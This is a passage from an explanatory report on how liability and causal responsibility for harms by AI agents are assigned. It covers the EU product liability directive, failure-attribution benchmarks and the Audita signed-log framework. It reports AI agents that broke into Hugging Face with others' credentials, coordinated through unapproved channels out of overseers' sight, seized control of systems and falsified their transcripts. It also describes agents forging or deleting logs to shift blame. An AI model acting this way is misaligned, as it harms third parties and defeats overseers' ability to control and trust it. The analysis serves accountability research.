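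The second presumption covers technically complex cases. Suppose there was no attacker and the agent deleted the files by itself, as PocketOS's agent did. To prove why, the father might have to explain the inner workings of an AI model. If that would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, he has to show only that a defect was a likely cause, and the court must then presume that it was the cause. The court can presume the defect itself in the same way. He has to argue that the difficulties exist, but not prove them or explain how the model's design creates them.

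The directive does not define "likely". The change could be large in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of probability. It may be much smaller in Ireland, where a civil claimant usually has to show only that something is more likely than not.

### How the maker can rebut a presumption

The maker has the right to rebut every presumption, but the directive does not specify what evidence is enough. In this case, its options would probably include these:

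| Presumption | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|
| The agent was defective, because the maker withheld evidence | Other evidence that the agent was as safe as people could expect |
| The defect caused the damage, because the damage is typical of it | Records showing that the drive had failed before the attack |
| A defect was the cause, because proof is too difficult and a defect is a likely cause | Evidence that the records give a clear answer, that a defect is an unlikely cause, or that something else deleted the files |

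The maker would have to show that the flaw played no part in the damage, for example because the attacker logged in with a stolen password. Proving that the attacker also contributed would not be enough, because a defect and an attack can both cause the same damage.

The outcome is less clear if the attacker had a stolen password but used the flaw instead. The maker could argue that the flaw was not a but-for cause, since the attacker would have got in anyway. Under the NESS test, the flaw is still a cause and the unused password is not, like the second fire that arrives too late. The directive does not define "causal link", so the answer could depend on national law.

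The maker also has separate defences, one of which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. That defence would fail here, because the maker had already found the flaw and written an update.

Another defence applies if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. A maker cannot use it for defects in software it still controls, or for a missing safety update it could have supplied. Software stays under a maker's control as long as the maker can update it. This defence may rarely be available for an agent that receives regular updates.

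### Who pays for the lost files

The directive excludes data used for work, even if the owner also uses it privately, so the father cannot claim the €4,000 for his accounts. His claim is therefore for €10,000. Whether he can also claim for distress depends on national law.

A court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the injured person's fault, and the preamble gives failing to install an update as an example. The directive sets no percentage. If the court deducts 20%, €8,000 remains. It cannot deduct more for the attacker's part, because a third party's act does not reduce the companies' liability.

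| Party | Position under the directive | What the father can recover from it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Liable as the manufacturer, including for a defective component | Up to €8,000 |
| Supplier | Liable because its component made the agent defective | Up to €8,000 |
| Shop | Liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the shop does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked | Normally nothing |
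| Attacker | Not covered, but the father can sue under ordinary national law | Depends on national law and on finding the attacker |

Suppose the attacker bears 40% of the fault for the €10,000 loss, the supplier 30%, the father 20% and the maker 10%. The maker and the supplier are jointly and severally liable, so the father can collect the full €8,000 that remains after his own share from either of them, but only once. If each company owed only its own share, as Tesla did in Miami, he would get €4,000 from the two companies combined. Under the directive, the companies rather than the father bear the risk that the attacker is never found.

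If the maker pays the €8,000, it can try to recover part of that from the supplier under national law. A court that divided the €8,000 in proportion to the two companies' fault would order the supplier to repay €6,000, and the maker would bear the remaining €2,000. Either company could also claim against the attacker if national law allowed it.

A contract could change this result. If the supplier was a small enterprise when it put the component on the market, and the maker agreed to waive its right of recourse, the maker could not recover anything from the supplier and would bear the whole €8,000. But such a contract cannot limit the father's rights, so he could still sue the supplier, which might then recover only the maker's €2,000 share. Unless the contract also covered that situation, the company he sued would bear most of the loss.

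The result also depends on whose files they were. If €3,000 of the recovery cost was for an adult daughter's files, she could bring her own claim. Her father's neglect would probably not reduce her compensation, because under the directive only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can do so. She would receive €3,000 and he would receive €5,600, which is 80% of the remaining €7,000.

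The father's case would be weaker if the agent had been safe when he bought it and only a new method of attack had made the update necessary. According to the preamble, a maker that supplied a security update should not be liable for the owner's failure to install it.

### Losses that the directive does not cover

Only natural persons (people, not companies) have a right to compensation. They can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Merck, PocketOS and Hugging Face would therefore have no claim under the directive even if their losses fell within its dates. An insurer that had paid the father could take over his claim, but Merck's insurers could not, because Merck would have had no claim to pass on.

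Purely financial losses do not qualify either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses. If the home agent had sent the father's savings to a fraudster, he would have needed another legal basis for his claim.

The directive also leaves a gap for harm caused during internal testing. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it commercially in the EU for the first time. If an unreleased model escaped from a test in the United States and wiped a European family's files, its developer would have a strong argument that it had done neither.

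People and companies can still sue under national rules on contracts or negligence, but without the directive's presumptions.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

The directive takes effect through national law, which each of the 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. In August, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven were at an earlier stage, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

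Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry draft. A family in a country that misses the deadline might have to rely on the old law, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

The national versions also differ on proof. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this, since it generally bars countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules. Another law firm, Covington (2025), notes that Denmark's draft lets courts order companies to create documents by compiling existing information, while Finland's does not require companies to create new material. Finland's approach is hard to reconcile with the directive's preamble,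 which includes newly compiled documents in the evidence claimants can seek.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have made evidence about high-risk AI systems easier to obtain. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Both companies and individuals could have used these rules.

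The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents revived the argument over AI liability. In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, the Socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger and asked for a liability law that also covers testing and development.

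Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety. Parts of the Act are not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has also said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

The AI Act may prevent some incidents, but it doesn't resolve the argument about compensation. Regulators can demand information from AI companies and fine them, but a fine doesn't repay the victim. Opponents of a new law have a better argument for waiting, because no court has yet applied the new product liability rules, so nobody knows how generously courts will interpret the presumptions. But those rulings wouldn't help a company in Hugging Face's position, because the directive doesn't let companies claim compensation.

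## Audita: calculating responsibility from the records of an agent system

A company in Hugging Face's position cannot rely on the directive's presumptions, so it would have to prove from records what the agents did and which of their actions mattered. People read such records slowly, and AI systems that read them make mistakes. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes changing the records. Agents would sign every command, a sealed log would preserve the commands, and software would calculate each agent's degree of responsibility for a harm.

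### Finding the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models could find the source of a failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 records of tasks that groups of cooperating agents failed. For each record, experts named one responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. A mistake was decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, which is a version of the but-for test. If several were decisive, the experts chose the earliest. This rule is a convention for picking one cause out of several, as was nineteenth-century insurance judges' preference for the cause nearest in time to the harm.

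The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The three experts found the work hard too. They spent about 84 hours on the labels and were at first unsure of 15–30% of them.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps how each step used the results of earlier ones before identifying which mistake mattered. In one record, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent overlooked one film when comparing two rankings, and the final answer was wrong. DeFA correctly picked the faulty comparison instead of the final answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that traces errors in a similar way. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests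 recent models with a plain prompt and no such tracing.

| Records | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Best original results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, all 184 records | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Longer records, from a hand-built system | Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Longer records, from a hand-built system | EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Shorter records, from automatically built systems | GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 65.1% | 52.4% |
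| Shorter records, from automatically built systems | EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% |

EMFA used GPT-4o, a much older model, so a good method can make up for a weaker model. The figures for Claude Opus 5 are rough, because the scores in that column differ in steps of 3.57 points, which implies a test on only 28 records. On long records, even the best of these methods miss the decisive step more often than they find it.

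DeFA did better on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where it found the faulty step in 80.3% of 300 text records. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each record in the benchmark is a successful run that failed after one error was inserted into it. The correct answer is therefore known, but the insertion can leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in the records from a text-game agent, the written reasoning stops after the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning gives the right answer 99.7% of the time. DeFA's 300 records included some from that agent, so its score may overstate how well it would do on real failures.

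Most of these methods also never test their answers. EMFA, for example, uses a model to judge whether repairing a step would have saved the task, but does not repair the step and rerun the task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) instead scores a diagnosis by rerunning the task with the proposed fix. This is a stricter test, but a fix can work without addressing the earliest cause.

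All these benchmarks mainly test whether a method can identify one culprit. If two agents each did enough to cause the failure, naming one of them is at best half the answer. A method that removes one action at a time finds no cause, because the other action still produces the failure. The but-for test fails for the same reason in the case of the two fires.

### How Audita works

Du and Chen designed Audita mainly for groups of machines under the control of AI models. Suppose that a planning agent in a warehouse tells a robot to speed up, and the robot comes dangerously close to a worker. Audita would handle the incident in five stages:

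1. Each agent signs its messages with a secret key. A message contains a command, the effect that the command should have, and references to the earlier messages that the agent is acting on. Each reference counts as an admission: the agent issued this command because of that message.
2. A recorder seals the messages in batches. Every batch has a digital fingerprint that depends on all the messages in it and on the batch before. If someone later changes or deletes a message, the record no longer matches the fingerprint. The manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator can each keep a copy of the fingerprint.
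3. An investigator defines the harm exactly, for example as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. The software follows the references back from the harm and checks whether each command's intended effect happened and contributed to it. Commands that never took effect drop out here.
4. The software calculates a degree of responsibility for each remaining contributor. It includes required messages that nobody sent, such as a missing order to halt.
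5. The software reruns the events without the supposed cause. It reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a margin set in advance.

The result follows the four parts of a negligence claim: whether each agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether its conduct contributed to the harm, and how bad the harm was. Breach and causation are separate findings, so either can be true of an agent without the other.

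### Actual causation and the degree of responsibility

The calculation in the fourth stage uses a definition of actual causation that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005 and Halpern revised in 2015. "Actual" means that it concerns one particular event, such as this collision, and not a general tendency, such as speeding robots causing collisions. A set of events *X* caused an outcome if three things are true:

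- *X* and the outcome both happened.
- Changing *X* would have prevented the outcome, if some other events *W* had stayed exactly as they were. *W* can be empty.
- No smaller part of *X* would pass the same test.

Keeping *W* fixed handles cases where one cause stops another from taking effect. In the case of the person who drinks poison and is beheaded before it works, the beheading is not a but-for cause, because the poison would have killed the person anyway. But if we keep fixed the fact that the poison never took effect and remove the beheading, the person lives, so the beheading is a cause.

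Hana Chockler and Halpern added a number in 2004. Their degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the contributor became a but-for cause. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so it scores 1. Something that is not a cause scores 0. Du and Chen use an equivalent for the revised definition:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

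Here |*X*| is the number of events in the smallest set that counts as a cause, and |*W*| is the number of events that must stay fixed. An agent that belongs to several such sets gets the highest degree among them.

This formula alone would give the axe a score of only 1/2, because *X* and *W* each contain one event. Audita would give it 1, because the check in the third stage has already removed the poison, so nothing needs to stay fixed. Du and Chen study incidents in which adding a contributor can never prevent the harm. They prove that *W* is always empty in these incidents, so the degree is 1 divided by the number of contributors that would have to be removed together. They also prove that a contributor to such an incident scores above 0 exactly when it passes the NESS test.

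### Working out the numbers

Suppose two planning agents each order the warehouse robot to speed up, and either order is enough to cause the collision. Preventing the collision requires removing both orders. This set has two members, so each order scores 1/2.

The same calculation applies to the UK Supreme Court's example of 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff. Suppose that 14 are needed. The bus would still fall if six people left, but not if seven left, because only 13 would remain. Any seven pushers therefore form a set, and each of the 20 scores 1/7. If 13 people had been enough, eight would have to leave and each would score 1/8.

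Audita gives a preempted command a score of 0. For example, if a supervisor halts the robot before it can obey a dangerous order, and a later order from another agent causes the collision, the first order scores 0 and the later order scores 1. Audita still reports that the agent that gave the first order breached its duty.

Audita also scores omissions. Suppose a sensor detects a worker, and a supervising agent is required to send a halt but doesn't. The robot keeps following an earlier, harmless order to move and hits the worker. Either withholding that order or sending the halt would have prevented the collision. The order and the omission each score 1, but only the supervising agent breached a duty.

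| Incident | Degree for each contributor | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two orders, either enough | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Three factors, any two enough | 1/2 each | 1.5 |
| Twenty people push, 14 needed | 1/7 each | about 2.86 |
| An order to move and a missing halt | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| A preempted order and a later one that takes effect | 0 and 1 | 1 |

These degrees cannot be used directly as shares of damages, because they need not add up to 1. If the bus was worth £70,000 and each pusher paid 1/7 of that, its owner would collect £200,000. On the plaintiffs' account of the Miami crash, the driver and Tesla would each score 1, which gives no basis for a 67–33 split.

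Scaling the degrees down until they add up to 1 doesn't solve the problem. In the incident with two orders, a dispatching agent passed the orders on and the robot carried them out. Both were but-for causes, so each scores 1, and the four degrees add up to 3. After scaling, each planner would owe a sixth of the loss, while the dispatcher and the robot would each owe a third for following orders. Audita marks the dispatcher and the robot as conduits so that a reader can discount their scores, but the formula leaves the discount to the reader's judgement. Du and Chen describe Audita's verdict as an input for courts and insurers, not a division of legal liability.

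The formula also gives a strange result when one party controls several interchangeable contributors. If one company employed all 20 pushers, the smallest set would still have seven members, so the company would score 1/7, although it could have saved the bus by itself. A developer that launched hundreds of redundant agents would look less responsible than one that launched a single agent. An investigator can avoid this by treating all of one company's agents as a single contributor, but has to make that choice before starting the calculation.

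Courts would disagree with some of Audita's results. In the first section's example of an alarm that nobody raised and nobody was on duty to answer, Audita scores each omission 1/2. If both parties had a duty to act, it would classify both as culpable, whereas courts mostly hold neither liable.

### Tests on mathematics problems and simulated accidents

Du and Chen first tested Audita on groups of AI models solving school mathematics problems. A planner set out the work, three solvers each produced an answer, an aggregator combined the answers by a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen inserted errors into some runs.

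Most failures had more than one cause, although the researchers had expected most to have only one. In 138 of the 145 failures they counted, a solver made a mistake and the aggregator also failed to apply a rule that would have caught it. Who&When shows signs of the same pattern. In 58.7% of its records, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others stayed silent during the decisive mistake, and a different agent was labeled as responsible.

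The second test used CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents. Du and Chen based its structures partly on 42 public records of real accidents. The table gives each method's error, which is the sum of the gaps between the degrees it reported and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect. The CulpaBench column shows the average error across five types of incident.

| Method | Mathematics problems | CulpaBench |
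|---|---|---|
| AI judge that reads the whole record | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one action at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values, a way of sharing credit from game theory | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without its check for breach of duty | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that never saw the correct mathematical answers did about as well, with an error of 0.159. This matters because people investigating real incidents rarely have the correct answers to check against.

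Du and Chen calculated CulpaBench's correct degrees of responsibility from the same definitions that Audita uses, but with separate software. Audita's score of 0.000 is therefore good evidence that its calculations are accurate, but not that its formula measures what a court or an engineer should care about. An AI judge that can name only one agent was also bound to lose points whenever two were responsible. On the smallest model that Du and Chen tried, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

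Two of the comparisons don't depend much on the formula. For one, Du and Chen simulated pairs of incidents with identical transcripts. Two commands took effect in the first incident of each pair, but one of them never reached its machine in the second. Anyone who reads only the transcript has to give the same answer for both incidents and will be wrong about one. The other comparison used 300 incidents in which an outside event caused the accident and no agent was responsible. Audita assigned no responsibility to any agent in these incidents, while the AI judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The judges ran on an older open-weight model, so newer ones may do better, but the result is a reason for caution when investigators ask an AI system to find the guilty agent in a record.

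The accident records also suggest that overdetermination is rare in factories. When any of the 42 accidents involved several failures, the failures had to combine to cause the harm. Du and Chen took their example of two commands, each sufficient on its own, from legal and philosophical writing. The but-for test may therefore usually be enough for ordinary robot accidents. The case for a graded measure is stronger for incidents with many redundant contributors, like the Hugging Face break-in.

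Audita has no clear advantage over AI judges when it can't rerun events. On the Who&When records, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita found the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%. AI judges using the same model found the right agent in 41–51% of cases and the right step in 26–34%.

### Protecting an agent that followed the rules

Du and Chen assume that some agents will try to shift blame. An agent might forge or delete messages, or behave in a way that makes someone else look responsible.

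The seals protect against forgery. When Du and Chen added forged messages to an ordinary unsigned log, the analysis assigned responsibility to an innocent agent in all 450 trials. With signatures and seals, the forgeries failed verification and the verdict did not change. Deletion is harder to undo, so when a message has been deleted, Audita reports a range instead of a single number. If someone deletes one of the two sufficient orders to speed up, the surviving order might have been the only cause, and its degree of responsibility becomes "between 1/2 and 1". Audita also reports that a message is missing and who wrote it.

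A dishonest agent can arrange its own behaviour so that the harm really does depend on what an innocent agent does, and no log can prevent this. Du and Chen simulated this in 600 incidents, and the innocent agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 in all of them. The calculation was correct, because the innocent agent had become a but-for cause.

Audita protects such an agent by separating involvement, which is the degree of responsibility, from culpability. Culpability also requires proof that the agent broke a rule registered in advance. That proof must come from the agent's own signed messages or its failure to send a required one, not from other agents' accusations. In the 600 incidents, Audita never found the innocent agent culpable, and it identified the agent that had set up the trap.

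This protection leaves some harmful mistakes unpunished, as negligence law does. A solver that follows every rule and still gets the wrong answer is involved but not culpable. Du and Chen prove that if honest mistakes are possible, no test based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every wrong answer that caused harm.

Audita's findings therefore depend heavily on who writes the rules. When Du and Chen kept the facts of each incident the same and changed only the rules, 69.8% of the findings on culpability changed. If a developer registered very few duties for its agents, Audita would rarely find them culpable.

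### The three assumptions and the Hugging Face break-in

Audita's guarantees hold only if investigators can rerun events exactly, agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key. The break-in at Hugging Face would have made all three conditions hard to meet.

Exact reruns are difficult even in a small test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task, restored each one and compared what followed with the original run. They used a fixed script in place of an AI model, so the only randomness came from tool failures. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. The saved states had omitted the position of the random number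 generator, and once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every run matched the original. The task's final result was the same throughout, which suggests that small divergences may not always matter.

Rerunning the Hugging Face break-in would require hundreds of agents, shared storage and another company's live servers, which have since changed. Only OpenAI could attempt it, but it has deactivated the main model, and the result would not be exact.

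When exact reruns are impossible, Audita repeats the events many times and estimates how much the risk falls. With 100 reruns of each version and a 5% chance of a false report, its formula requires the observed risk to fall by about 30 percentage points more than the chosen margin. With 1,000 reruns, this drops to about nine points. Removing one agent out of 700 would probably reduce the risk by far less than either amount, so investigators would have to test large groups. But the time for an exact calculation roughly doubles with each contributor added. It took 62 seconds for 14 interacting contributors, and at that rate 30 would take about 47 days.

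Audita's biggest problem is its reliance on the recorded channel. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination between agents off the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility it should have found, though it did not assign any responsibility wrongly. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents at OpenAI coordinated through channels nobody had approved. An official log would have shown hundreds of agents turning to the same target, but not why. The messages OpenAI later recovered had no signatures to prove who had sent them.

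References would not have filled the gap, because they rely on agents to state honestly which message they are acting on. An agent that wants to hide an instruction from the board could cite its original task instead.

The agents used other people's credentials to get into Hugging Face, and some later gained wide control of the system that held the message board. If the signing keys had been on a computer that the agents could control, one agent could have signed as another. Keeping the keys in separate hardware would make this harder. Even a valid signature proves who sent a message but doesn't prove that the message is true. Some agents falsified results in their own transcripts, and a sealed log would have preserved the false entries. Audita could catch such an entry only by comparing it with an independent record of what had happened on the target machine.

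Many of the likely causes also lay outside any exchange between agents, in choices that people at OpenAI made about training, safeguards and when to stop the test. Audita can include human supervisors, but only if someone registers their duties. Registering a duty to halt the test after an alert would have been useful here, because the record would then have shown any unanswered alert as an omission by a named supervisor.

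A factory that runs fixed models on its own computers and sends every command through one channel comes much closer to meeting the assumptions. Du and Chen have so far tested Audita only in simulation.

### Whether the chain of responsibility has an end

Audita assumes that the facts and a set of rules determine how responsible each party was. Burgess (2026) doubts that they always do, arguing in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that with many AI agents "there may be no unique and logical end to a chain ..."

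Burgess reasons from promise theory, which studies cooperation between independent parties. Its basic rule is that a party can make promises only about its own behaviour. Nobody can guarantee that someone else will obey a command, so the recipient chooses whether to obey. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle. A language model that recommends a harmful action is responsible for its reply, but the agent that accepts the recommendation is responsible for acting on it. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the person who decided to use the whole arrangement is ultimately responsible for that decision.

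Tracing the chain may not lead to one party, for several reasons. Different companies may own the model, the agent and the tools, and the combination can change with every request. A particular decision may have no traceable link to any human. Observers may also judge the same promise by different standards. Burgess therefore expects investigators will usually have to settle for a compromise between several parties' intentions, and suggests that society might one day treat an advanced agent as responsible in its own right.

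The principle has some appeal in the Hugging Face case because at least one agent declined to join the attack, so those that joined were not simply forced to. Audita would mark an agent that relayed a command unchanged as a conduit and look for the agent that introduced the error, whereas Burgess would ask why the relaying agent accepted the command.

Applied strictly, however, the principle also assigns responsibility to the victim. Burgess writes that tools are responsible for the access they allow, and Hugging Face's servers accepted the dataset that let the agents in. Burgess adds that the AI agent is responsible for cleaning up any mess involving third parties, but does not explain how to weigh that against the responsibility of the party that allowed the access. Under tort law, the answer depends on who was careless and whether the harm was foreseeable. The principle also favours developers,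 since it treats a customer who has accepted the terms of use as responsible for using the product safely, which is nearly the opposite of the EU directive's position.

The two positions overlap. Burgess accepts that investigators can still trace behaviour to its source if the parties fix their promises in enough detail beforehand, which is much the same as registering duties in Audita. Du and Chen report that changing the rules reversed most findings on culpability, which supports Burgess's doubt that the record contains one correct answer. Investigators who can rerun the events can calculate whether a command made a difference, but the calculation cannot determine which duties the agents, their users and their developers should have had.
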